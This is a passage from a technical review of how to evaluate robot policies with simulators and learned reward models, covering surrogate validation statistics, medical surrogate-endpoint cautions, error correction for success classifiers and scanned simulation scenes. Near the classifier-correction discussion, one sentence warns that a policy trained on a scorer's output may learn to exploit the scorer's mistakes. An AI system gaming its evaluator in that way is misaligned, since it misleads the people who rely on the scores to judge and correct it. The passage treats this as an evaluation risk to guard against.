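| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |

The correlation across policies is exactly 1. But policy A succeeds physically in 64 of the 80 scenes where it succeeds in the simulator, and in 16 of the 20 where it fails there. Both rates are 80%, so the simulated result doesn't help predict the physical one. The correlation across trials is 0 for every policy. Pooling all 300 trials would give a correlation of 0.24, but only because the policies differ from one another. An evaluator could use this simulator to rank policies, but not to identify dangerous scenes. Nor could they use it to reduce the noise in a small set of physical results for one policy, since that requires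 correlation across trials.

Conversely, a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome within each group and still give the wrong answer about which group did better. Baker and Kramer (2003) showed this with a graph of two patient groups in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. Suppose a reward model scores rollouts, and the true score is always 0.9 times the model's score for an old policy but 0.6 times for a new one, perhaps because the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of mistakes under the new policy. Within each policy, the correlation across trials is 1. If the model's scores average 0.6 for the old policy and 0.8 for the new one, the true averages are 0.54 and 0.48, so the reward model scores the worse policy higher.

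Many studies calculate a single correlation over every pairing of policy and task. *H2RBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, does this with 16 pairings and argues that combining tasks gives a more reliable estimate. Combining tasks does give more data points, but a surrogate can get a high correlation just by reproducing which tasks are easier. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of physical trials on an easy task and in 20% and 10% on a hard one, while the surrogate's rates are 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one. The pooled correlation is 0.96, although the surrogate ranks the two policies in the wrong order on both tasks.

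H2RBench also calculates the MMRV within each task, which avoids this problem but can mislead a user who must choose one policy for all tasks. Suppose policy A's real rates on two tasks are 90% and 40%, and policy B's are 50% on both. If the surrogate gives A 60% and 10%, and B 50% and 90%, it orders the policies correctly on each task and its MMRV is 0. But it gives B the higher average, although B's real average is 15 points lower than A's. Viola therefore recommends publishing each policy's real and surrogate averages with the MMRV, or preferably the full tables.

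### How little a few policies prove

Most checks of a surrogate compare only a handful of policies. With three, a random ranking is correct one time in six. The usual confidence interval for a Pearson correlation starts by converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Fisher's method converts a correlation r to z = artanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(N − 3), where N is the number of policies, and converts the two ends back to get a 95% interval. VLA-Arena's correlation with the real robot under new layouts was 0.86 over five policies. This gives a z of 1.29 and a margin of 1.39, so the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.99. The data are compatible with anything from a useless simulator to a nearly perfect one. The same correlation over 20 policies would give an interval from 0.67 to 0.94.

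To validate a surrogate in medicine, the German health-assessment institute IQWiG requires the lower limit of this interval to be above 0.85, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. To meet that standard, a robot simulator would need at least 7 policies if the observed correlation is 0.98, 15 if it is 0.95, and 86 if it is 0.90.

The correlation also depends on which policies the evaluator includes. Suppose four good policies have real success rates of 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%, and the surrogate gives them 84%, 80%, 86% and 82%, so the correlation is 0. Adding one broken policy that scores 10% in both raises it to 0.995, though the surrogate is no better at separating the good ones. A developer choosing among good policies should also calculate the correlation without the broken one.

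### When the surrogate improves and the true outcome worsens

Doctors have long experience with surrogates. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, describe how this went wrong for drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats are associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from cardiac complications, and the drugs did suppress them. More than 200,000 people a year took the drugs in the United States before a trial tested their effect on survival. In that trial, 63 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 on a placebo.

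In statistics, the surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome on average, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a set of probabilities for heart drugs that applies equally well to a robot.

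Suppose a reward model checks whether the gripper has closed firmly on an object, and the true outcome is whether the object reaches the shelf. Thirty percent of the objects are heavy and the rest are light. Heavy objects reach the shelf 98% of the time with a firm grip and always fall without one. Light objects reach the shelf 99% of the time with a firm grip and 98% of the time without one. The old policy firmly grips 98% of heavy objects and 2% of light ones. The new policy firmly grips 79% of heavy objects and 99% of light ones.

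The share of firm grips rises from 31% to 93%, and a firm grip never lowers the chance of success. But the success rate falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, because the new policy drops more of the heavy objects. Multiplying the 62-point gain in firm grips by their average benefit of 30 points would have predicted a 19-point improvement. Yin, Liu and colleagues explain that this multiplication is valid when no hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, but here the object's weight affects both.

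The classic safeguard is the Prentice criterion, which a statistician of that name proposed in 1989. For a surrogate score S and a true outcome Y, it requires

P(Y | S, policy) = P(Y | S)

In other words, rollouts with the same surrogate score must have the same chance of real success whichever policy produced them. The grip example is far from meeting this condition. Without a firm grip, the old policy succeeds 97% of the time because it is nearly always carrying a light object, while the new policy succeeds only 10% of the time because it is usually carrying a heavy one. An evaluator with paired trials can check the condition by grouping rollouts by surrogate score and comparing real success between policies within each group.

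Few surrogates meet the criterion exactly, so medical researchers now usually examine agreement at two levels, across patients and across treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that breast cancer patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of relapse, other serious events or death of other patients. But across 12 clinical trials, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. Patients correspond to scenes in robot testing and treatments to policies, so this surrogate agreed with the real outcome across scenes but almost not at all across policies.

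One reason Buyse and colleagues give is that a treatment can affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. Similarly, a robot policy that moves faster may put more plates on the shelf but also crack more of them. If the reward model scores only where the plates end up, the faster policy will score higher despite the extra damage.

### Predicting performance and training policies

Developers also train policies in simulators, and one that is bad for evaluation may still be good for training. In *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021) propose separate measures for the two uses. A proxy domain is any setting that stands in for the real one, such as a simulator or a smaller, cheaper robot. Courchesne and colleagues reject the test of sending the same commands to the real robot and its proxy and comparing the camera images, because many visible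 differences don't affect the task.

One way to check a surrogate is to compare every pair of policies on all the measures that define the task, first using the surrogate and then using physical trials. A pair scores 1 if the first policy is at least as good on every measure, 0 if the second is, and 0.5 if each is better on some measure. The surrogate's error is the sum of the differences between its scores and those from the physical trials. A score of 0.5 is useful where safety matters, because one policy may finish more tasks while another breaks fewer objects, and a single average would hide that conflict.

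The team tested this on ten programs that steer small cars through a model town, measuring how far each drove and how long it lasted before its car crashed. When they varied the wheel alignment in the simulator, the error was lowest at the real car's setting.

In one study, a driving network trained only on real data needed 9,000 labelled examples to reach its best performance. After training in a simulator with the camera tilted by 19°, the network scored 47 out of 60 on the real car before seeing any real data, and needed only 250 real examples to match that performance. With a badly wrong tilt of 3°, it first scored 4 but still needed only 1,000 real examples. Because even a badly wrong simulator can greatly reduce the real data needed, success at training policies is weak evidence that a simulator can evaluate them.

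### A validation procedure

The evaluator should first write down the decision that the surrogate will inform and the largest acceptable error. The next step is to draw scenes at random from the range of interest and run every policy in each scene, both physically and in the surrogate. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from 2,989 paired recordings of eight tasks, about half from human-operated robots and half from policies. They removed rollouts whose outcome was still unclear after human review. Removing them makes the data cleaner but probably overstates agreement, because a deployed surrogate also has to score unclear cases.

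The policies should include weak and failing ones, because testing whether a surrogate detects failure requires failed trials. If every policy succeeds 90% of the time, a surrogate that always predicts success will be right in 90% of trials.

Developers should set aside some policies to test the surrogate after it is finished. They usually adjust friction, camera position or scoring thresholds until the surrogate matches the physical results they have, so agreement on the policies behind those results may only show that the adjustment worked. Ma and colleagues kept their test episodes out of the training data, but a user who plans to score new policies should also hold out whole policies, preferably of a different design. Viola calculates that a 95% guarantee covering one new policy from the same pool needs at least 19 tested policies to be informative in every case. The robot studies in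 Viola's collection compared at most eight policies.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat some physical trials to find the noise ceiling, the best agreement that even a perfect surrogate could reach. If a policy succeeds in a certain scene 80% of the time, two physical runs there will disagree 32% of the time. Average rates are noisy too. If the true rates of the policies have variance V and average p, and each policy gets n physical trials, a surrogate that reproduced the true rates exactly would have an expected correlation of roughly

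r_max = √[V / (V + p(1 − p)/n)]

With success rates around 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points between policies, the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.67 at 20 trials per policy and 0.90 at 100. An observed correlation of 0.65 would therefore be excellent with 20 trials per policy but disappointing with 100. In practice, the variance between policies, V, is unknown, so the evaluator estimates the ceiling by running two separate batches of physical trials, correlating their success rates and taking the square root.

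Too few physical trials also limit what a validation can guarantee. For four robot experiments that reported their trial counts, Viola allowed each true rate to lie anywhere in its 95% interval. Under that assumption, even a perfect surrogate could not guarantee a choice within five points of the best in any of the four experiments. The published results should therefore include the number of trials behind every rate, along with the full tables, the mean error, and both kinds of correlation with their intervals.

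The check needs repeating when new kinds of policy appear. Buyse and colleagues describe a cautionary example from trials in advanced colorectal cancer, which used the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. Across 10 early trials, treatment effects on the surrogate explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more drugs had become available for patients whose disease had progressed, effects on the surrogate explained 46% of that variation.

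## Scoring recorded trials with a learned reward model

A laboratory that films every trial soon has more video than its staff can watch. The embodied reward models introduced earlier can score the recordings instead. Tian and colleagues write such a model as

R_θ(o₁, …, o_T; c) → r₁, …, r_T

where oₜ is the set of camera images at moment t, c is the written instruction, rₜ is the score for that moment, and θ stands for the parameters the model learned in training. To compare two trials, an evaluator adds up each trial's scores or takes the last one. To estimate a success rate, the evaluator sets a threshold and counts the trials that score above it.

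### How the main kinds of reward model work

Successful demonstrations provide a free training signal, because the robot has done none of the task at the start and all of it at the end. ReWiND, a small neural network, learns to give a frame 40% of the way through such a recording a score of 0.4. It also needs examples of failure, which its developers make by altering the successful recordings. Running part of a video backwards, for instance, makes the gripper approach a cup and then retreat. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, training minimises

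Σₜ [(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²]

where T is the number of frames, rₜ is the score for frame t of the real recording, and rₜ⁻ is the score for frame t of the altered one, which should be 0. Nobody has to label anything, but the method has blind spots. A pause by the demonstrator counts as progress, and reversing a successful video never shows a cup falling over.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) needs no training on robot data. It uses a vision-language model, a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. The evaluator gives the model the frames of a trial in shuffled order and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. The frames are shuffled because the model could otherwise answer with rising numbers regardless of what the frames show.

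Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that smaller open models understand the video well enough but are bad at producing numbers. Their method therefore avoids numbers. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True":

rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

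Scoring longer and longer clips from the start of the recording shows how the score changes over time. On recordings from 33 public datasets, these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the order of the frames using the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.22 for GVL using the same model. The score also depends on the instruction. Over 150 successful recordings, it averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, equivalent to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

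Other developers fine-tune, or further train, a vision-language model on robot recordings. Dopamine learns to predict progress by comparing frames, and is designed to receive a picture of the finished task as well as the instruction. RoboReward rates a recording from 1 to 5. Its developers create examples of failure by pairing real recordings with instructions the robot didn't carry out, so a video of a robot closing a drawer might be used as a failed attempt to open it.

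Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a use for real failures that nobody has labelled in detail. It is hard to say how much progress a robot had made at each moment of a failed attempt, but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a success. Their model, Robometer, therefore learns from pairs of recordings as well as single ones. Its training minimises

L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref

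L_prog penalises errors in predicted progress, and L_succ penalises errors in predicting whether the task is complete at each frame. L_pref is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when judging which of two recordings is better. The penalty is 0.22 when p is 80% and 1.61 when p is 20%. A pair may contain a success and a failure, a recording of the right task and one of a different task, or a normal video and a partly reversed one. Each recording contributes eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality. The training set has over a million recordings and covers 21 types of robot.

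### Testing the scores on failed attempts

Many papers report value-order correlation, which is the correlation between a model's scores and the times of the frames in successful recordings. This is a weak test because a model that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1. A more useful test checks whether the model scores good attempts higher than bad ones. Liang and colleagues ran both tests on 976 recordings from three institutions. None of the recordings had been in any model's training data. For the second test, they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of attempts that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly.

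| Model | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward (larger version) | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. To find out what helped, Liang and colleagues retrained Robometer with parts removed. With progress targets alone, its tau was 0.31. Learning from pairs raised it to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The value-order correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have seen almost no improvement.

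Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward on the simpler question of whether an attempt succeeded, using 279 recordings of low-cost robot arms (150 successes and 129 failures). Their success score combined the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" from the start to the end of the recording with its preference for "Yes" over "No" when asked about the whole video.

The best version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.965, compared with 0.930 for Robometer and 0.728 for GVL on the same recordings. The curve plots the share of successes that a threshold accepts against the share of failures it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 150 successes and 129 failures form 19,350 such pairs, and the best version's scores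 put about 680 of them in the wrong order. Even when the area is high, the evaluator still has to choose a threshold, and a bad choice can give a badly wrong success rate.

Each team's comparison favours its own model. TOPReward beats Robometer in Chen and colleagues' tests but ranks attempts far worse than Robometer in Liang and colleagues'. The teams used different recordings, and small differences in how each ran the other's method may matter too. For example, Chen and colleagues found that wrapping the prompt in a model's usual chat format can substantially reduce performance. An evaluator choosing between the two models should test both on recordings from their own robot.

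*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) compared Flora, a new fine-tuned scorer from Nvidia, with ten general models, including GPT-6 Astra. On 2,831 recordings that people had rated from 1 to 5, Flora's ratings were off by 0.40 points on average, against 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for RoboReward. Flora's advantage over GPT-6 Astra came from partly completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on complete successes and failures. It was also better at ranking 567 attempts, with a tau of 0.82 against Flora's 0.72. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.64, so general models are improving quickly at this task.

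The same study also tested whether models could find the moment when something went wrong. Flora labels every half second of a recording as normal, suboptimal or a failure. In 40 recordings of two-armed robots, people had labelled 300 moments as failures. Flora found 53% of them and GPT-6 Astra found none. GPT-6 Astra's written explanation sometimes correctly described a part falling onto the table, but it labelled the moment only "suboptimal". Flora also marked about 11% of the 3,942 normal moments as failures. It therefore caught about 160 real failures and raised about 430 false alarms, so at most 27% of its failure labels were correct. The recordings came from Nvidia's own collection, which may favour a scorer trained on Nvidia's labels.

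### Why reward models give credit for collisions and spills

Tian and colleagues found that reward models score trials too high by testing ReWiND, Dopamine and GVL running on GPT-5. They took pairs of RoboArena videos that showed the same task but had different human scores, and checked whether each model's total scores put the two videos in the same order. Random guessing would be right half the time. For picking up and placing objects, the three models' order matched the human one on 72% to 77% of pairs. The match rate fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human scores.

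In one recording from the team's laboratory, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND still went up.

Tian and colleagues attribute this problem to a shortage of recorded failures. Laboratories avoid dangerous behaviour because it damages equipment, and they often discard the failures that do happen, since most policies learn by imitating experts. In the remaining recordings, the robot nearly always succeeds once its hand moves towards the right object. A reward model trained on them can learn to give high scores for that movement, largely regardless of what happens along the way.

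To test this explanation, the team added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Agreement on pouring and tool use improved, by about 10%, only when the prompt also included a score for every moment of a failed attempt. To get those scores, the team sampled ten sets from GVL for each pair of attempts and kept one that agreed with the human preference.

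This only partly supports the explanation. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller for a task with no recorded failures. The largest gains also relied on extra human judgments, not just the videos. Robometer's results are better evidence, because adding recordings of failures to its training improved its ranking of new recordings, including some from robots that were not in its training data.

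Tian and colleagues argue that web videos don't teach a model which robot behaviour people would reject, or how severely. This is their reply to the objection that general models have already been trained on many web videos of accidents. GPT-6 Astra tends to describe a fall and then call it "suboptimal", which is consistent with their argument.

Another objection is that video lacks information needed to score a trial, because a camera can't measure force or touch. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these attempts accurately without those signals. But RoboArena's evaluators were with the robot, so they could hear a collision or look from another angle.

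Tests on a wider range of recordings suggest that visibility does matter. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. Models did well when the outcome was visible from how an object moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may do better.

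*FailBench* also gives reason to doubt that more failure data always helps. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised models directly with the general models they were built from, and all five did worse. RoboReward missed all 30 failures from one source. Earlier collections of failures mostly came from a single site and often included staged mistakes or edited videos, so models trained on them may have learned to spot the staging or editing. A wide range of real failures seems to help, rather than just more examples labelled "failure".

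Some researchers would rather build models that estimate their own uncertainty than collect more failures. Tian and colleagues point out that without failures, it is very hard to measure how often a model scores a failure as a success. An evaluator needs that error rate to correct the success rate estimated from the model's scores.

### Correcting a success rate for the scorer's mistakes

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, trained a classifier to judge whether a robot had completed a task, and tested it on 500 simulated attempts with known outcomes:

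| True outcome | Classifier said success | Classifier said failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 268 | 8 | 276 |
| Failure | 24 | 200 | 224 |
| Total | 292 | 208 | 500 |

The classifier was right 93.6% of the time. It classified 292 of 500 trials as successes (58.4%), when the true number was 276 (55.2%).

The correction uses two properties of the classifier. Sensitivity, s, is the share of successes it accepts, here 268/276 or 97.1%. Specificity, c, is the share of failures it rejects, here 200/224 or 89.3%. If the true success rate is π, the classifier accepts a share s of the successes and wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the failures. The reported rate q is therefore

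q = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With these numbers, π = (0.584 + 0.893 − 1)/(0.971 + 0.893 − 1) = 0.477/0.864, or 55.2%. The formula has to give the right answer here because s and c were measured on the same 500 attempts. It is useful for new recordings that nobody has labelled. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

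The bias depends on the true success rate, so subtracting 3.2 points from every result would not correct it. If a policy succeeded 10% of the time, this classifier would report about 19%, because it would mistake some of the many failures for successes. Above a true rate of about 79%, it would underestimate the rate, because it would miss more successes than it accepted failures.

The correction also widens the margin of error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

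[q(1 − q)/n + π²s(1 − s)/n₊ + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/n₋] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of newly scored recordings, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of known successes and failures used to measure s and c. If the classifier scored 500 new recordings and again reported 58.4%, the 95% margin would grow from 4.3 points either way to 5.6. Scoring more recordings shrinks only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would stay at about 2.5 points until people labelled more recordings to measure s and c.

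A poor classifier makes the correction almost useless. The term s + c − 1 equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The best model on *FailBench*'s assembly tasks has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, so the term is only 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 makes the margin of error from scoring new recordings five times as wide, and the evaluator would need 25 times as many recordings to make up for it.

Researchers rarely have enough labelled trials on physical robots to measure s and c well. Liu and colleagues had 80 recordings for each of their four real-robot tasks. For each task, they used 50 to train a classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. The policy that produced the recordings succeeded about 31% of the time, so each test set probably included about ten failures. A classifier that rejected all ten could still wrongly accept as many as 26% of failures in the long run, at 95% confidence.

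### When a new policy fails in new ways

The formula assumes s and c stay the same from one policy to the next. But specificity is an average over many kinds of failure, and a new policy may produce a different mix of failures.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 5% of attempts in which the robot never grasps the bowl, but 50% of those in which the bowl slips off the plate just after release. If one in eight of the old policy's failures is a slip, the classifier accepts about 11% of its failures, close to the measured rate. Suppose a new policy grasps more reliably but places the bowl carelessly, so half of its failures are slips. The classifier then accepts 27.5% of its failures. If the new policy's true success rate is 50%, the classifier's estimate is 62.3%, and correcting it with the specificity measured on the old policy lowers it only to 59.7%. The new policy therefore looks better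 than the old one, whose success rate is 55.2%, even though it is worse.

Scoring more recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake, but having a person check a small sample probably would. Under the old policy, about 8% of the recordings that the classifier accepted were really failures. In this example, the share rises to 22% under the new one, so a person checking 50 randomly chosen accepted recordings would expect to find about 11 failures instead of 4. The evaluator should then measure s and c again on a random sample of the new policy's recordings. They should take the same precaution when they switch from scoring real video to scoring video generated by a world model, and when developers have trained the policy on the scorer's output, because the policy may have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

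Error rates also differ between tasks. Liang and colleagues tested how well Robometer detected failures in 100 trials with a Franka arm. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel. A correction based on the banana task would therefore not be safe to use for the towel task.

### Cameras, thresholds and human checks

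The recording must show whatever decides the outcome. Liu and colleagues' classifier for simulated attempts used a front camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, because the arm can hide the object from one of them. Cropping can help when the important area is small. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, then judge the cropped video. Cropping raised the model's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell on four of the 14 sources, so evaluators should test cropping on their own recordings first.

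The recording also has to continue until the objects have settled. In one of Liu and colleagues' real-robot tasks, a bottle must stay upright after the gripper withdraws, and in one type of failure it falls as soon as the gripper lets go. Their scoring method could miss this because it rates many short clips from each recording and averages the two highest ratings, so a bottle that stands briefly and then falls might still pass. For such tasks, the scorer should give the final seconds the most weight.

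The evaluator should set the threshold using labelled recordings from outside the test, and then keep it fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation with 500 separate recordings and applied the same threshold to every policy. Adjusting it for each policy would change s and c and make the results impossible to compare. The evaluator must also apply the threshold to raw scores. For its progress charts, TOPReward rescales each recording's scores to run from 0 to 1, so even a complete failure reaches 1 at some point.

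A person can review recordings that score close to the threshold or on which models disagree. The three strongest models in *FailBench* were all wrong on only 134 of the 2,197 attempts, so if a person correctly judged every attempt on which they disagreed, the remaining error rate would be about 6%. However, the models' individual error rates suggest that the person would have to judge nearly half of the attempts. A simple majority vote needed no human work, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model. People should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because a model can be confidently wrong about a kind of failure it has never encountered.

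Evaluators need to score harm separately from success. In the lid example, the robot may finish with the lid on the table, and a single success score would not show the collision. Robometer has no output for safety, although Liang and colleagues suggest adding one. Flora's "failure" label covers both unsafe events and major task failures, so counting those labels would not give a rate of harm. An evaluator can instead ask a separate question about each type of harm, such as whether the robot hit the bowl, and measure sensitivity and specificity for each question.

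Because harm is rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of collisions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless trials. If 10 of 1,000 trials involve a collision, it will flag 9 of those collisions and about 50 harmless trials. A person can watch those 59 recordings in about an hour and remove the false alarms. To estimate how many collisions the detector missed, the reviewer also needs to watch a random sample of the 941 trials it did not flag.

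## Running the policy in a physics simulator

A physics simulator alternates between calculating how things move and letting the policy react to the resulting images. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a simulator for a low-cost arm in which the policy acts 30 times a second and the physics advances 240 times a second. The same neural network can run in the simulator and on the real robot, so errors in the estimate come mainly from differences between the simulated scene and the real one.

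### Copying a real scene

The engineer first films the scene. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) describes a system that needs one video of the background and one of the robot, each two to five minutes long. Each robot needs scanning only once. A printed board in the scene sets the scale. Software turns the videos into a model made of many small coloured discs, a method called Gaussian splatting. The discs reproduce the scene from any viewpoint, and the software computes a solid surface from them for simulated objects to rest on. It also attaches the robot's discs to the parts of its arm so that they move together.

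The objects the robot will handle need separate models. In PolaRiS, the engineer photographs each one, and a generative model builds its full shape, including the sides the photographs don't show. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of this work and starts from a single video. The software cuts one object out of the image, fills in what was behind it, and repeats this until no objects are left. For a drawer or a lid, a vision-language model labels the moving parts and writes code for the joints. A second model checks how the joints move in the simulator and flags what needs correcting.

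SimFoundry takes about five minutes per object to run, and a person can spend another three minutes correcting the object's position and size. In the most cluttered test scenes, these corrections reduced the average position error from 1.8 cm to 0.7 cm.

The simulated cameras must show the scene from the same angle as the real ones. For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues adjusted the robot and cameras until the table edges and the gripper roughly lined up with a real image. They also matched colours by hand, projecting photographs onto objects and copying the robot's colours in an image editor. Gaussian splatting captures the room's lighting automatically, but shadows between objects may be missing.

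Engineers usually guess masses and friction. Li and colleagues looked up typical values for each material, SimFoundry gets estimates from a vision-language model, and PolaRiS uses a default density unless the engineer enters a mass. Looking up a value is quick, but a bad guess can change the result. Measuring gives better values and takes a few minutes per object. The engineer can weigh the object, then place it on a board and tilt the board until the object starts to slide. The tangent of the board's angle from horizontal at that point is the coefficient of static friction.

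The simulated motors also have to respond like the real ones. Li and colleagues replayed commands from published robot recordings in the simulator, so this step needed no new physical trials. A program then searched for the motor stiffness p and damping d that minimise

L(p, d) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + rotation error

where xₜ is the gripper's recorded position at moment t, x′ₜ is its simulated position and T is the number of moments. Before this correction, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up. The correction also improved the ranking of policies. On the can task, the MMRV was 0.031 with the fitted values and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

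Finally, the engineer writes the success check. In SO-101 Bench, the robot succeeds at putting one object next to another if their outlines end within two inches of each other and the robot has let go. Both conditions must hold for five seconds, so an object that topples out of place doesn't count. The attempt fails if any other object moves more than an inch. The simulator registers a touch when any part of the robot presses on an object with more than 0.05 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-gram coin.

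Jain and colleagues estimate that a new scene takes under 20 minutes of human effort, including the success check, and under an hour in total. After that, rollouts need little labour. SIMPLER ran at seven times real-time speed on one consumer graphics card. The PolaRiS experiments used more than 93,000 simulated rollouts. Running that many on real robots would take nearly 3,900 hours of labour, at two and a half minutes per rollout as in the OpenVLA comparison.

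### From SIMPLER to scanned scenes

SIMPLER showed in 2024 that researchers could rank policies trained on real data in a simulated scene that did not exactly copy the real one. Li and colleagues placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects. The correlation between simulated and real success across six policies averaged 0.924 over three groups of tasks.

Small visual details had large effects. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies, so the weakness seen in simulation also existed on the real robot.

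A flat photograph can't show the room from a moving camera, so SIMPLER doesn't work for policies that use a camera on the robot's wrist, as most recent ones do. Its scenes also took a lot of manual work to build. RobotArena ∞ automated this work by turning existing demonstration videos into simulated scenes, and its developers used it to test six policies, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). In 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER against 1,115 new physical rollouts of five policies. Hickok describes SIMPLER's agreement with the real ranking as weak, so its earlier result didn't carry over to these policies.

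Three more recent projects measured agreement in scenes rebuilt from scans or video:

| | PolaRiS | SimFoundry | SO-101 Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 5 | 5 on four tasks, 3 on three | 5 |
| Tasks | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Physical trials | 600 | 725 | 225 |
| Agreement measured | Across policies | Across policies | Across policies and across trials |
| Correlation across policies | 0.83, average over tasks | 0.911, average over tasks | 0.90, all tasks combined |

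### PolaRiS and retraining before the test

Jain and colleagues also tested their policies on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes. After training on LIBERO's data, nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of its tasks, so the benchmark was too easy to distinguish between policies whose real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

Without further training, the policies' results in PolaRiS's scanned scenes correlated too weakly with their real performance to rank them. The team therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data before testing it in simulation. The simulated data consisted of about 350 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the robot in 15 other scenes that contained none of the test objects. The training usually takes less than 25 minutes, and the demonstrations can be reused for new scenes.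 After this training, the correlation was at least 0.81 on all six tasks.

Because of the extra training, the networks tested in the simulator differed slightly from the original policies used in the physical trials. This difference is acceptable for ranking policies if the extra training affects them all similarly, but it weakens any claim about a policy's actual success rate. Too much extra training also lowered the correlation. An evaluator can't use the method on a policy whose developer doesn't allow further training.

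Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS without the extra training. In their own scenes, its correlation averaged about 0.31 across six tasks. On the seventh, every policy failed in simulation, so the correlation was undefined. The result supports Jain and colleagues' finding that the training matters, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two systems as their developers intended them to be used.

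### SimFoundry's high correlation and low success rates

SimFoundry achieved its average correlation of 0.911 without retraining policies for the simulator. On four simpler tasks, such as putting a cup in a bowl, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 9 percentage points. On the three harder tasks, the simulated rates were too low by an average of 36 percentage points. One policy threw away trash in 48% of real trials but only 4% of simulated ones, yet the correlation for that task was 0.91.

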